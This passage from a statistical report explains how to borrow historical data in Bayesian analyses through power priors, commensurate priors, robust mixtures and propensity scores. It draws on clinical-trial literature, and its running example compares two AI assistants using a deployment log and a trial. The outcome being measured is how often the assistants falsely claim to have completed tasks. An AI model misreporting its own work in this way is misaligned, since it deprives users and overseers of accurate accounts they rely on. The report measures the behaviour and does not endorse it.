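A fully Bayesian analyst would treat a0 as unknown, give it a prior π(a0), usually a beta distribution, and estimate it together with θ. The obvious way to write this is the joint power prior:

p(θ, a0 | log) ∝ p(log | θ)^a0 × p0(θ) × π(a0)

It looks harmless, but it has a serious flaw. Define

Z(a0) = ∫ p(log | θ)^a0 × p0(θ) dθ

Integrating θ out of the joint power prior leaves a distribution for a0 that is proportional to Z(a0) × π(a0), not π(a0). The log has changed the distribution of a0 before the trial has produced any data. This can't be right, because a0 is supposed to express how well the log matches the trial, and the log alone contains no information about that.

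*Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (Ye, Han et al., 2022) describes a related problem. Under the likelihood principle, multiplying a likelihood by a constant shouldn't affect a Bayesian analysis. In the joint power prior, the constant is also raised to the power a0, so it no longer cancels. Two analysts with the same data can therefore get different answers if they write the likelihood with different constants.

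The running example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose both analysts give a0 a uniform prior. The first writes the log's likelihood as the probability of the 50,000 outcomes in the order they occurred, and gets a posterior mean for a0 of about 0.0004, or 21 borrowed conversations. The second writes it as the probability of 400 failures in any order, and gets about 0.12, or 6,000 borrowed conversations. The two likelihoods differ only by the number of ways to arrange 400 failures among 50,000 conversations, which does not depend on A's failure rate. Ye and colleagues note that in practice the joint power prior tends to push a0 towards zero, as it does for the first analyst, so much of the outside data goes unused.

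The remedy is to divide by Z(a0), which gives the normalised power prior:

p(θ, a0 | log) = [p(log | θ)^a0 × p0(θ) / Z(a0)] × π(a0)

For every a0, the bracketed term is now a proper distribution for θ, and the prior for a0 is the one the analyst chose. Any constant in the likelihood cancels, so both analysts would get the same posterior mean for a0, about 0.49.

For failure counts, Z(a0) has the closed form B(1 + a0·y0, 1 + a0·(n0 − y0)), apart from a constant that cancels, so a company that works with simple counts has no reason to leave it out. In a regression that adjusts for the type of task or the user's language, Z(a0) usually has no closed form, and the software requires its value at every a0 it tries. Chen and colleagues describe the common solution, implemented in the *hdbayes* package, of estimating Z(a0) accurately at a few values of a0 and interpolating between them.

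Chen and Lu's shortcut for estimating Z(a0) is to fit the unnormalised version to the outside data alone, with a uniform prior on a0. The resulting distribution of a0 is proportional to Z(a0), and ordinary software can sample from it. The shortcut worked well in their binomial example but poorly at first in a regression, where almost all the samples of a0 fell near zero and the estimate of Z(a0) at larger values was far too low. Since Z(a0) is in the denominator, this underestimate pushed a0 upwards and led to too much borrowing. Chen and Lu removed most of the error by estimating Z(1) separately and joining the two parts with a straight line on the log scale.

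In the running example, even the correct calculation comes close to pooling everything, which is disturbing because the method is supposed to adapt to disagreement. The posterior mean of a0 is 0.49, which corresponds to about 24,500 borrowed conversations. A's estimated failure rate is 0.84%, and the difference from B is about 1.06 points, or 2.4 standard deviations. If the trial had agreed perfectly with the log, with 8 failures in 1,000, the posterior mean of a0 would have been 0.51, so the gap of 0.4 points reduced it by only 0.02.

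This is largely due to the uniform prior. It puts 98% of its probability on values of a0 above 0.02, where the log outweighs A's arm of the trial, so it is less neutral than it looks. Once a0 is above about 0.1, the discounted log is much more precise than the trial, and increasing a0 hardly changes how probable the trial's result is. The trial therefore provides almost no evidence about where a0 lies between 0.1 and 1, and the posterior for a0 is nearly as flat as the prior.

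### Limits as the data grow

Larger samples only partly solve this, because a0 approaches 0 when the sources disagree but does not approach 1 when they agree.

Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2023), in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, study the case of agreement. They assume normal data with known standard errors, a flat initial prior for θ, a Beta(p, q) prior for a0, and identical estimates from the two sources. As the new study grows without limit, the posterior of a0 approaches

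Beta(p + ½, q)

If an unlimited amount of new data agrees perfectly with the historical data, a uniform prior on a0, Beta(1, 1), becomes Beta(3/2, 1), and the mean of a0 rises only from 0.5 to 0.6. The same result holds approximately for binomial data. Agreement between the datasets therefore cannot produce full pooling (a0 = 1) unless the prior on a0 is already concentrated near 1.

Pawel and colleagues illustrate this with two trials of the antibiotics fidaxomicin and vancomycin. The trials found nearly identical risk ratios, 1.16 and 1.17, yet the posterior of a0 hardly differed from the uniform prior. The posterior also changes slowly as the estimates diverge. Even if the new study had no sampling error and the estimates were three historical standard errors apart, the posterior would peak only slightly, at around 0.1.

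Shen, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) prove in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* that, for any beta prior on a0, the posterior of a0 concentrates at 0 as both datasets grow, if the ratio of their sizes stays constant and their estimates differ by a fixed, nonzero amount. The proof covers a broad family of distributions that includes the binomial, and they extend it to generalised linear models, which include logistic regression. The result holds however small the difference is, so with enough data, even a discrepancy too small to matter in practice drives a0 to zero.

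Suppose the company had a hundred times as much data with the same failure rates: 1,200 failures in 100,000 trial conversations with A, and 40,000 in a log of five million. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean of a0 would fall from 0.49 to roughly 0.0004. That would still borrow about 2,000 conversations from the log, a modest supplement to a trial of that size. Reznik argues that a0 should collapse to zero in this way because the number of conversations worth borrowing has a ceiling, so a0 has to shrink as the log grows. On this view, the real loss is that a0 fails to reach 1 when the sources agree.

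Shen and colleagues do not accept that this is a flaw. They argue that expecting a0 to settle at 1 means expecting two datasets to establish exchangeability, which is notoriously difficult. Pawel and colleagues explain their own result similarly, saying that each dataset counts as one unit of information about a0 and there are only two. The two groups agree on the cause but disagree on whether it is a fault of the method. Either way, a company with one log and one modest trial should expect its prior for a0 to largely determine how much is borrowed from the log.

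### Choosing the prior for a0

Shen and colleagues propose choosing the prior on a0 by how the resulting posterior behaves. The analyst first states the maximum tolerable difference between the two sources. A computer then searches for the beta prior that brings the posterior of a0 closest to two targets. The target is Beta(10, 1), which is concentrated near 1, if the sources agree exactly, and Beta(1, 10), which is concentrated near 0, if they differ by the maximum. The search minimises a weighted average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences from these targets, and the analyst chooses the weights according to whether borrowing from good data or avoiding bad data matters more.

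A second version of the method drops the targets and minimises the mean squared error of the final estimate, averaged over the same two situations. Shen and colleagues describe this version as more conservative than the first.

They apply both to a trial of the drug belimumab in 92 children with lupus, using data from 1,125 adults. The estimated effect, as a log odds ratio, was 0.371 in the children and 0.481 in the adults. The table shows how the prior for a0 affects the estimate for children.

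| Prior for a0 | How chosen | Posterior mean | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(5.5, 5.5) | Divergence from targets | 0.47 | 0.15 to 0.79 |
| Beta(2, 5) | Mean squared error | 0.47 | 0.04 to 0.89 |
| Beta(1, 1) | Uniform | 0.47 | 0.12 to 0.83 |
| Beta(1, 10) | Sceptical, for comparison | 0.44 | −0.13 to 1.00 |

The mean barely changed, but only the sceptical prior gave an interval that included zero. The maximum tolerable difference was 0.481, equal to the whole effect in adults, which was generous because it would allow for a drug that does nothing for children. In a second example, with two trials of interferon for melanoma whose results pointed in opposite directions, the mean-squared-error version borrowed more than the other version, and the credible interval included zero under every prior tested.

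The proposal improves on the habitual use of a uniform prior because it requires the analyst to state how large a difference would be acceptable. However, the suggested targets allow much too much borrowing from a deployment log. Beta(1, 10) is meant to represent little borrowing, but its mean of 0.09 corresponds to about 4,500 conversations from the company's log, more than four times the number in A's arm of the trial. A target such as Beta(1, 100), whose mean corresponds to about 500 conversations, would be closer to what was intended.

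### A power likelihood for observational data

Power priors were designed for earlier trials, where the main worry is that patients or procedures have changed. In a log, users also choose which system to use. Lin, Tarp and Evans (2023), in *Combining experimental and observational data through a power likelihood*, adapt the method to this kind of data. They multiply the likelihood of the trial by the likelihood of the observational data raised to a power η:

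p(θ | both) ∝ p(trial | θ) × p(observational | θ)^η × p(θ)

The formula is the same as for a power prior, with η, which Lin and colleagues call the learning rate, in place of a0, but the justification is different. When an observational dataset has unmeasured confounding, the analyst's model wrongly describes the process that produced the data, and a power below 1 limits how much this distorts the estimates.

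Their model uses the same parameters for the causal effect in both sources, but separate parameters for the mix of patients and for how patients came to be treated. It assumes that patients with the same relevant characteristics would benefit equally in both sources, while the overall level of risk may differ. For a company with logs of both A and B, the equivalent is to borrow the difference between the two systems from the logs.

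The method chooses η by how well the combined model predicts the trial, in four steps.

1. Take a grid of values of η from 0 to 1, and compute the posterior for each.
2. For each η, estimate how well the posterior would predict a trial participant whose outcome it has not used. In principle this means leaving out one participant at a time, but an approximation avoids refitting the model each time.
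3. Average the logarithms of the predicted probabilities. The result estimates the expected log predictive density.
4. Keep the η with the highest value.

The score uses only trial participants because random assignment makes the trial's causal relationship trustworthy. Lin and colleagues prove that if the bias in the observational data stays fixed, or shrinks more slowly than sampling error as the data grow, the chosen η goes to zero and the estimate converges on the true effect.

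They tested the method on simulated trials of 500 people with 1,000 observational records each. Without hidden confounding, the average η was 0.80, and the mean squared error of the average effect was 54% lower than with the trial alone. With moderate confounding, η fell to 0.27 and the gain to 14%. With the strongest confounding, η was 0.08 and the gain had almost vanished, at 1%. The 95% intervals contained the true average effect in 91% to 98% of the simulations, although no theorem guarantees this. (Borrowing can also raise the rate of false positives, which a good average error may hide.)

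Lin and colleagues applied the method to real data from PIONEER 6, a trial that randomly assigned 3,183 people with type 2 diabetes and high cardiovascular risk to oral semaglutide or a placebo. They looked at heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths within one year, and used US health insurance claims as the observational data. In the trial alone, the risk was 1.32 percentage points lower with semaglutide. The 95% interval narrowly included zero, running from 2.71 points lower to 0.06 points higher.

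The researchers did most of the work before borrowing any data. They applied the trial's entry rules to the claims records and removed patients unlike any in the trial. The first analysis used only untreated patients from the trial's recruitment period, which left 3,968 records, and matched them one to one with trial participants. The estimated reduction became 1.36 points, with an interval from 0.23 to 2.42. The second analysis also used treated patients. Hardly anyone in the claims data had taken semaglutide during the trial, so the researchers had to include records from two years before and two years after it. The average η was 0.6, and the estimate was 1.33 points, with an interval from 0.19 to 2.41. Both intervals were about 20% narrower than the trial's own, and both excluded zero.

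The estimate moved by no more than 0.04 points, which is reassuring because it suggests the additional data mainly added precision. But the close agreement can't rule out confounding that is small or cancels out, and the result went from inconclusive to significant only because of the insurance records. Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that their score rewards predicting outcomes well in general, which isn't quite the same as estimating the treatment effect well.

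In the company's case, the log changes the estimate much more. If the company scored A's arm in the same way, leaving out one conversation at a time, the best a0 would be about 0.03. The difference from B would then be 0.90 points, or 1.9 standard deviations, just short of the usual threshold. But the total score over all 1,000 conversations is only 0.17 lower at a0 = 1 than at 0.03, so the trial provides almost no evidence for choosing one value over the other.

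## Commensurate priors and robust mixture priors

A power prior assumes that system A fails at the same rate in the log and in the trial. Any doubt about this goes into the discount. The commensurate prior, which the biostatistician Brian Hobbs and colleagues introduced in 2011, drops the assumption. It keeps A's failure rate in the log, φ, separate from A's failure rate in the trial, θ, and specifies how far apart the two are likely to be. *The scale transformed power prior for use with historical data* (2021) gives its general form, which for a single rate is

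p(θ, φ | log) ∝ p(log | φ) × N(θ; φ, tau²) × p0(θ)

Here N(θ; φ, tau²) is a normal density for θ, centred on φ with standard deviation tau, and p0(θ) is the initial prior. If tau is zero, the two rates are identical and the analysis pools the data. If tau is very large, the log has almost no influence on θ.

This report uses tau for the standard deviation, so a larger tau means less borrowing. Most papers in the clinical literature use it for the precision, which is one divided by the variance, so in those papers a larger tau means more borrowing.

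### The normal case, step by step

The arithmetic is simple if both observed rates are treated as normally distributed. All the figures below are in percentage points.

1. The log's observed rate is 0.8, with a standard error s0 of 0.04. With a flat prior on φ, the log alone gives φ ~ N(0.8, s0²).
2. The trial's true rate θ lies around φ with spread tau. The two variances add, so the prior for θ is N(0.8, s0² + tau²).
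3. The trial's observed rate is 1.2, with a standard error s of 0.34. Bayes' rule averages 0.8 and 1.2, weighting each by the inverse of its variance.

The weight on the log is therefore

[1/(s0² + tau²)] / [1/(s0² + tau²) + 1/s²]

Suppose the company sets tau at 0.2 points, which means it is 95% sure that the two rates differ by less than about 0.4 points. The inverse variances are then about 24.0 for the log and 8.4 for the trial, so the log gets 74% of the weight. A's estimated failure rate is 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 1.2 = 0.90%, with a standard deviation of 1/√32.5 = 0.18 points.

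B's observed rate is 1.8%, with a standard error of 0.42 points. The difference between B and A rises from 0.60 points to 0.90, or from 1.1 standard deviations to 2.0. (These figures use the observed rates. The power-prior calculations used B's posterior mean of 1.90%, which made the differences slightly larger.)

Under the model, about 0.1 points of the observed 0.4-point gap between the trial and the log come from a real difference between the sources, and the other 0.3 from sampling error, nearly all of it in the trial. This split depends on the choice of tau. An analyst who thinks the trial's tasks were clearly harder should use a larger tau or move the centre of the prior. If the company had reason to think the log understates A's rate by about 0.2 points, it could centre the prior on 1.0% and keep the same spread. A's estimate would then be 1.05%, and the difference from B would fall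 to 0.75 points, or 1.6 standard deviations.

### The equivalent discount

For normal data, raising the log's likelihood to the power a0 divides its variance by a0, as *Power Priors Based on Multiple Historical Studies for Binary Outcomes* explains. A power prior for A's rate is therefore N(0.8, s0²/a0), while the commensurate prior is N(0.8, s0² + tau²). The two are the same distribution if

a0 = s0² / (s0² + tau²)

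With s0 = 0.04 and tau = 0.2, a0 is about 0.038, which is equivalent to borrowing about 1,900 of the log's 50,000 conversations.

*Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* gives the same relation using a hierarchical model, in which both rates vary around a common mean with standard deviation ν. The difference between the two rates has variance 2ν², so tau² = 2ν² and a0 = 1/(2ν²/s0² + 1). *ANPP* (2024), a paper on a variant of the power prior for several historical datasets, credits Chen and Ibrahim with working out the link in 2006 as a guide to choosing a0. The link helps with this choice because most people find it easier to judge how far two failure rates might differ than to judge what power to raise a likelihood to.

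### A cap on what the log can add

The two priors agree for a log of a given size but diverge as the log grows. If the company had fixed a0 at 0.038 and later received a log of five million conversations, it would borrow about 190,000 of them, and the trial's 1,000 would hardly matter. With tau fixed at 0.2 points, it would borrow just under 2,000.

The reason is that a longer log reduces s0 but not tau. The prior's information about θ, measured as one divided by its variance, is 1/(s0² + tau²), which can never exceed 1/tau². For tau = 0.2 points the ceiling is 25 per squared point. A single conversation with a failure rate of 0.8% provides about 1/79 of a unit, so the ceiling is worth about 25 × 79, or roughly 2,000 conversations, however many millions the company has logged. (At the trial's observed rate of 1.2%, each conversation provides less information and the ceiling is worth nearly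 3,000.)

Reznik's formula for the best a0 implies a similar ceiling, but using it requires knowing the actual gap between the two rates, whereas setting tau requires only a judgement about the gap's likely size.

The cap also means that most of a long log adds little. At tau = 0.2, a log of 5,000 conversations provides the equivalent of about 1,400 conversations, compared with 1,900 for the log of 50,000. Halving tau to 0.1 raises the cap fourfold, to nearly 8,000. A company that wants more from its log should therefore try to justify a smaller tau, for example by having the trial's graders relabel a sample, rather than collect more conversations.

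Finally, the cap guarantees the trial some influence. Even with an infinitely long log, A's arm of the trial would keep about 25% of the weight at tau = 0.2. The estimate can still be inaccurate if the true gap is much larger than tau, because the other three quarters of the weight goes to the wrong rate.

### Priors for tau

Nearly everything now depends on tau, so a Bayesian may want to treat it as unknown and give it a prior. There are two common choices for that prior.

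A half-normal prior is the positive half of a normal distribution centred on zero, so it makes larger differences progressively less likely. Chen and colleagues use such priors for the between-study standard deviation in a hierarchical model, and point out that the prior's scale largely determines how much is borrowed. In the running example, neither 0.2 points nor 1 point looks like an extreme scale for a half-normal prior on tau, but the results differ. With a scale of 0.2 points, the log's average weight is about 80% and A's estimated failure rate is 0.88%. With a scale of 1 point, the average weight is about 42% and the estimate is 1.03%.

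A spike-and-slab prior assumes that the sources either agree almost exactly (the spike) or may differ by almost any amount (the slab). Chen and colleagues place the spike at a precision of 200 and spread the slab roughly evenly over precisions from 0 to 3. They warn that these are general recommendations and that the parameter's scale depends on the model.

The warning matters for a log of rare failures. In a logistic regression, the spread applies to the log odds of failure. A precision of 200 is a spread of about 0.07 in log odds, or less than 0.06 percentage points at a failure rate of 0.8%. If the spike were correct, the company would borrow about 17,000 conversations, compared with fewer than 400 anywhere in the main part of the slab. A tau of 0.2 points corresponds to a precision of about 16, which lies between the slab and the spike, and the default prior practically rules it out.

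*Bayesian integration G-formula for platform SMART designs allowing for adding new treatments* (Wang, Bose and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler version with two fixed precisions, 0.1 and 20, and equal prior weight on each. The paper considers a trial that adds a treatment partway through, with patients from before the change serving as the outside data. In simulations where outcomes had shifted over time, simple pooling produced biased estimates and intervals that contained the true value too rarely. With the commensurate priors, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time.

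The choice of prior for the precision can affect how much a commensurate prior borrows from historical data, even when that choice is called "noninformative". Wang, Poulin-Costello and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating hybrid controls methodology in early-phase oncology trials*, compared three priors for the precision in simulations based on a small bladder-cancer trial and two larger historical ones. Their "informative" prior, a gamma distribution with shape 1 and rate 0.001, has a mean precision of 1,000 and borrows heavily. Their noninformative prior, a gamma distribution with shape and rate both 0.001, borrows less. With the third, a half-Cauchy distribution on the square root of the precision, the amount of borrowing depends more on the data. They preferred the noninformative gamma prior, especially when treatment effects differed between the trials.

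### Why one log says almost nothing about tau

Zhu and colleagues explain that information about the between-source spread comes from the number of datasets, not the number of people in them. A company with one log and one trial has observed only one gap between sources, so its data can't settle how large the spread is.

The running example shows how little a single gap can establish. Once sampling error is included, a gap of 0.4 points is most probable if tau is 0.20. But it is only 2% less probable if tau is zero, and 6% less probable if tau is 0.4. The data therefore barely distinguish full pooling from a spread that would limit borrowing to about 500 conversations. (The exact beta-binomial calculation for the power prior put the best a0 at 0.02, which corresponds to a tau of 0.28. With so flat a curve, even the normal approximation is enough to move the peak.)

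A bigger trial would not help much. Even if the company measured both rates perfectly and found a gap of 0.4 points, that gap would still be a single draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and unknown standard deviation tau. The 95% confidence interval for tau would run from about 0.18 to 13 points. Pawel and colleagues found the same problem with the normalised power prior, where one historical study gives very little information about the discount.

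Zhu and colleagues warn that splitting a dataset and treating the parts as separate sources may underestimate the true variation between studies, and dividing a log into weeks or regions carries the same risk. The weeks of a log share the same product, the same grader and mostly the same users, so the variation between them is weak evidence of how far any of them is from a trial with paid participants. A record of how earlier forecasts from logs compared with later measurements is better evidence, because each release adds another observed difference between forecast and measurement.

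With one historical source, the commensurate prior and the meta-analytic hierarchical model are the same up to a factor of two in the variance, so switching to the commensurate prior doesn't remove this sensitivity. Some authors still treat the sensitivity as a reason to prefer the commensurate prior. Wang, Bose and colleagues cite work by Hobbs showing that the hierarchical model depends too much on the prior for its variance when there is only one historical study, and they focus on other priors, including the commensurate one.

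### Robust mixture priors

Another weakness of the normal model is that, with tau fixed, the weight on the log doesn't depend on how far the trial's rate is from the log's. If the trial found three times as many failures as the log predicted, the estimate would still be pulled most of the way back to the log.

Heinz Schmidli and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2014. Their robust prior is a mixture of an informative component, which borrows from outside data, and a vague component, which hardly borrows at all. They built the informative component from several earlier studies, using a hierarchical model to predict the rate in a new study. With a single log, the company can use the commensurate prior with a fixed tau instead:

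p(θ | log) = w × N(θ; 0.8, s0² + 0.2²) + (1 − w) × N(θ; 0.8, 1²)

The vague component has a standard deviation of 1 point, and w is the prior probability that borrowing is appropriate. Let m1 be the probability density of the trial's result under the informative component, and m2 its density under the vague one. After the trial, the weight on borrowing becomes

w′ = w·m1 / (w·m1 + (1 − w)·m2)

Suppose the company starts with equal weights. The informative component predicts a trial rate of 0.8, with a total standard deviation of 0.40 points including the trial's sampling error. Its density at the observed rate of 1.2 is 0.60. The vague component has a total standard deviation of 1.06 and a density of 0.35 at the same point. The weight on borrowing therefore rises from 0.50 to 0.60/(0.60 + 0.35), or about 0.63.

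The 0.4-point gap increases confidence in the log because the vague component spreads its probability over a wide range of results, so it assigns less to a rate near 1.2% than the informative component does. The posterior mixes an estimate of 0.90% (weight 0.63) with one of 1.16% (weight 0.37). Its mean is 1.00%, which differs from B by 0.80 points, or about 1.6 standard deviations.

The table shows what would happen if the graders had found other numbers of failures among A's 1,000 trial conversations. Each row uses the trial's own standard error.

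| Failures from A | Trial rate | Estimate with tau fixed at 0.2 | Updated weight on borrowing | Estimate with the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8% | 0.80% | 0.75 | 0.80% |
| 12 | 1.2% | 0.90% | 0.63 | 1.00% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.97% | 0.39 | 1.29% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 1.01% | 0.17 | 1.67% |
| 24 | 2.4% | 1.04% | 0.05 | 2.04% |

With 24 failures, the fixed-tau estimate is still close to 1%, which few people would find credible, while the mixture gives the log almost no weight. The mixture protects less against moderate conflicts, because the trial's failure rate has to be about twice the log's before the weight on borrowing falls clearly below one half.

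The width of the vague component has an effect that is easy to get backwards. An analyst might widen it in the belief that a vaguer prior is more cautious. But widening it lowers m2, which increases the weight on borrowing. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the updated weight in the running example would be 0.76. With a Beta(1, 1) distribution, which treats a failure rate of 90% as no less likely than one of 1%, it would be about 0.98, and the mixture would offer almost no protection against a gap of this size. The vague component should cover the rates that would be plausible if the log were irrelevant, and no more. (A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point also puts some probability on negative failure rates, so a real analysis would use beta distributions or work in log odds.)

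The initial weight w is another choice the data can't settle. The review of extrapolation methods describes a 2007 proposal by Hsiao and colleagues for trials that extend a drug's results from one region to another. Under that proposal, the new region's regulator would set the weight in advance. A similar arrangement would suit a company evaluating its own model, because the company has an interest in the result.

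### Whether a mixture borrows dynamically

In dynamic borrowing, the strength of the borrowing depends on how well the two sources agree. Statisticians disagree about whether robust mixture priors qualify. Zhu and colleagues argue that they do not, because once the analyst has specified w, the prior contains a fixed amount of information and Bayes' rule incorporates all of it. In their view, the mixture is simply a heavy-tailed prior, which makes it robust to conflict with the data but doesn't make the borrowing adaptive.

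Chen and colleagues, however, classify Schmidli's prior as a dynamic borrowing prior and give the formula for the updated weight. Wang, Bose and colleagues also count it as dynamic borrowing, and the review of extrapolation methods lists mixtures among its adaptive methods.

The disagreement is about whether to call this borrowing dynamic, not about the calculation. In the table, the same prior gives borrowing a weight of 0.75 when the sources agree and 0.05 when they conflict badly, so the borrowing is dynamic in the ordinary sense. Zhu and colleagues are right that the prior itself never changes, but the same is true of other methods that count as dynamic. A commensurate prior with a half-normal distribution on tau also becomes a single fixed, heavy-tailed prior for θ once the analyst integrates over tau. If a fixed prior ruled out dynamic borrowing, few fully Bayesian methods would count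 as dynamic.

Their argument is still a practical warning that an initial weight of 0.5 is a strong assumption about the log, not a neutral starting point that the data will correct. In the running example, the data would have moved an initial weight of 0.2 to 0.30 and one of 0.8 to 0.87.

Zhu and colleagues prefer the self-adapting mixture prior, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023. It uses a likelihood ratio to set w, the starting weight on borrowing, from the trial's data. The analyst first specifies a difference large enough to matter, say 0.6 percentage points. The log's failure rate is 0.8%, so the ratio compares that rate with 1.4%. Twelve failures in 1,000 conversations are about half as probable at 0.8% as at 1.4%, so w would be about 0.33. Bayes' rule then raises the weight to about 0.46.

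This procedure uses the trial's result twice, first to set the weight and then to update it. Chen and colleagues therefore class it as empirical Bayes and leave it out of their comparison. They also found it hard to choose a difference that would make the procedure comparable with the other priors.

### Stating limits on the bias

If the data can't determine tau, the analyst can report the results for several values. *B-CALM* (Asiaee and Pal, 2026) uses this approach to combine a randomised trial with a larger observational study. It puts a prior on the bias of the observational data and makes the prior's spread the main setting of a sensitivity analysis.

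Their model separates two kinds of bias. In the company's terms, let μ(z) be A's failure rate in the trial on tasks of type z, and d(z) the difference between B and A on those tasks. The log then has

- A's failure rate: μ(z) + b0(z)
- difference between B and A: d(z) + bΔ(z)

The baseline bias, b0, is the gap in A's rate between the log and the trial. The comparative bias, bΔ, is the error in the logged difference between the systems, which can arise, for example, if people with harder tasks chose B. Both biases can vary with the type of task. If the prior on bΔ has zero mean and zero spread, the analysis pools the logged difference with the trial difference. As the spread becomes very large, the logged difference contributes almost nothing. An analyst who knows the likely direction of the confounding can give the prior a nonzero mean.

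Asiaee and Pal prove that the cap on information applies here too. For a single overall difference, an observational study of n people is worth

n / (1 + n·σb²/σ²)

trial participants, where σb is the spread of the prior on the bias and σ² is the variance of the observational data per person. As n grows, this approaches σ²/σb² and no more. They extend the result to differences that vary by type of person, and show that uncertainty about how to match people across the two sources lowers the ceiling further.

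In simulations with 250 or 500 trial participants and 5,000 observational records, the method's 90% intervals contained the true effect 94% of the time on average, compared with 58% for pooling. The typical error was about a third smaller than with the trial alone. Coverage was lowest, at 86%, when bias was moderate, because the procedure for weighting different values of the spread still favoured borrowing. A conservative fixed value would have avoided this drop but widened the intervals. The simulations used fixed descriptions of each person, so they did not test the part of the method that learns to match people across sources.

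Their application to real data resembles the company's problem because the outside data covered only one arm. They added 15,150 health records, as external controls, to a childhood obesity trial with 385 participants. With the selected spread for the baseline bias, the 90% interval was 9.4% narrower than the interval from the trial alone. Pooling, which assumes no bias, made it 28.9% narrower. The selected spread was 0.05 on the outcome's scale, one twelfth of the value they used to represent a sceptic, so even the 9.4% gain depends on a fairly optimistic view of the records.

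Asiaee and Pal recommend choosing the values of the spread in advance and reporting the whole curve. Here is the curve for the running example.

| tau | Conversations borrowed | A's estimated rate | B minus A | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 0.81% | 0.99 points | 2.4 |
| 0.1 points | 6,800 | 0.84% | 0.96 points | 2.2 |
| 0.2 points | 1,900 | 0.90% | 0.90 points | 2.0 |
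| 0.4 points | 490 | 1.03% | 0.77 points | 1.6 |
| 1 point | 80 | 1.16% | 0.64 points | 1.2 |
| No borrowing | 0 | 1.20% | 0.60 points | 1.1 |

The 95% interval for the difference excludes zero only if tau is no more than about 0.20 points. So instead of debating priors, the release committee can ask whether the company has good evidence that A's failure rates in the log and in the trial are usually within 0.2 points of each other.

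## Confounding in comparisons drawn from logs

Suppose B has been sold alongside A for some months, and the company has 50,000 logged conversations from each. It wants to use the whole difference between their logged failure rates as prior information. Nobody assigned tasks to the two systems at random, so whatever determined which system got a task may also have affected how likely the task was to fail.

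### How a task reaches a system

In products with a model menu, users choose the model, and those with hard work tend to pick the one they believe is stronger. Some turn to it only after a cheaper model has failed, so its logs accumulate tasks that another model has already failed. Other products use a router, software that picks a model for each request, typically based on an estimate of the request's difficulty and the cost of serving it. A company may also open a new model first to paying customers or volunteers, and may move people to a smaller model once they reach a usage limit, which happens mostly to heavy users.

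The analyst can learn much more about routing and rollouts than about users' choices. The company has the router's code and its own rollout rules, and it can save the inputs to both. It usually has no record of why a user opened the menu and chose B.

### Two identical systems, one point apart

Suppose that assistants A and B each falsely claim completion on 0.6% of ordinary tasks and 2.6% of agentic tasks, meaning long tasks in which the assistant uses tools. However, agentic tasks make up 10% of A's log and 60% of B's.

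| Task type (invented data) | A: failures / conversations | B: failures / conversations | Failure rate, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 270 / 45,000 | 120 / 20,000 | 0.6% and 0.6% |
| Agentic | 130 / 5,000 | 780 / 30,000 | 2.6% and 2.6% |
| All | 400 / 50,000 | 900 / 50,000 | 0.8% and 1.8% |

B appears to fail 1.0 percentage point more often. The standard error of this difference is only 0.07 points, so sampling error can't explain it. The whole difference comes from how the tasks reached the systems.

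If the log records the task type, the analyst can easily correct for it by comparing the systems within each type and reweighting the results to the trial's mix of tasks, say 30% agentic. Here the comparison shows no difference within either type. Stratifying reduces precision slightly because A's log has only 5,000 agentic conversations, which raises the standard error of the difference to about 0.09 points.

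If the log doesn't record the task type, the difference stays at 1.0 points. The totals of 400 and 900 failures are what the company would expect if B were worse by 1.0 points on every kind of task.

In practice, a classifier would probably label the tasks, and it would make mistakes. Suppose it labels a fifth of the agentic tasks as ordinary. The "ordinary" group then includes 1,000 agentic conversations from A and 6,000 from B, and the failure rates in that group are 0.64% and 1.06%. After stratifying, a bias of about 0.3 percentage points remains, half the difference the company found in its trial. *Inclusion of nonrandomized studies of interventions in systematic reviews of interventions*, guidance for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, warns that matching and regression assume the analyst knows all the confounders and has measured them validly, and a company that knows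 task type is a confounder may still measure it inaccurately.

### Routing without overlap

Now suppose that a router sends every ordinary task to A and every agentic task to B. The logged failure rates are 0.6% and 2.6%, so two identical systems appear to differ by 2.0 points. Even a perfect record of the task type doesn't help, because A has no agentic conversations to compare with B's. The comparison lacks overlap, which requires that for every kind of task x

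0 < P(B | X = x) < 1

A regression would still produce an estimate by assuming that A's results on ordinary tasks indicate how A would do on agentic ones.

An almost deterministic router is nearly as bad. If it sent one agentic task in a thousand to A, A would have handled 35 of the 35,000 agentic tasks in the two logs, with about one failure expected. A's estimated failure rate on agentic tasks would depend almost entirely on whether that one failure happened.

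If a router uses a sharp cutoff, an analyst can compare the systems on tasks near it. For example, if the router scores difficulty from 0 to 100 and sends everything above 70 to B, tasks with scores of 69 and 71 are nearly alike but go to different systems. The guidance lists this design, called regression discontinuity, among those useful for causal conclusions under certain assumptions. It estimates the difference between the systems only for tasks near the cutoff. A simpler option for a company that controls the router is to have it ignore the cutoff for a random 1% of requests.

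### Propensity scores before borrowing

Stratifying works well for one recorded characteristic. With forty of them, most combinations would contain few conversations or none. The standard solution is the propensity score, which condenses the characteristics into one number, the probability that a conversation with characteristics x went to B:

e(x) = P(B | X = x)

Among conversations with the same score, the recorded characteristics have the same distribution for both systems. In the example, the score is 20,000/65,000 = 0.31 for ordinary tasks and 30,000/35,000 = 0.86 for agentic ones.

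Weighting gives each of B's conversations a weight of 1/e(x) and each of A's a weight of 1/(1 − e(x)). Each agentic conversation with A then counts seven times, because A has so few of them. Both systems have a weighted failure rate of 1.3%, the same as the rate for the two logs combined. But the unequal weights reduce the information in A's log to that of roughly 29,500 equally weighted conversations.

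Matching means pairing conversations from one system with similar ones from the other and dropping the rest. This would give 20,000 ordinary pairs and 5,000 agentic pairs, with a failure rate of 1.0% for both systems, so the difference is again zero. However, the matched set is 20% agentic, which differs from the share in either log and in the trial. If B were worse than A only on agentic tasks, the estimated difference would depend on that share.

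Both methods assume that, among conversations with the same recorded characteristics, the choice of system was unrelated to how likely the task was to fail. They also require overlap and a reasonable model for the score. A user's earlier failed attempt with A is an important characteristic to include, and including it is legitimate because it came before the choice of system.

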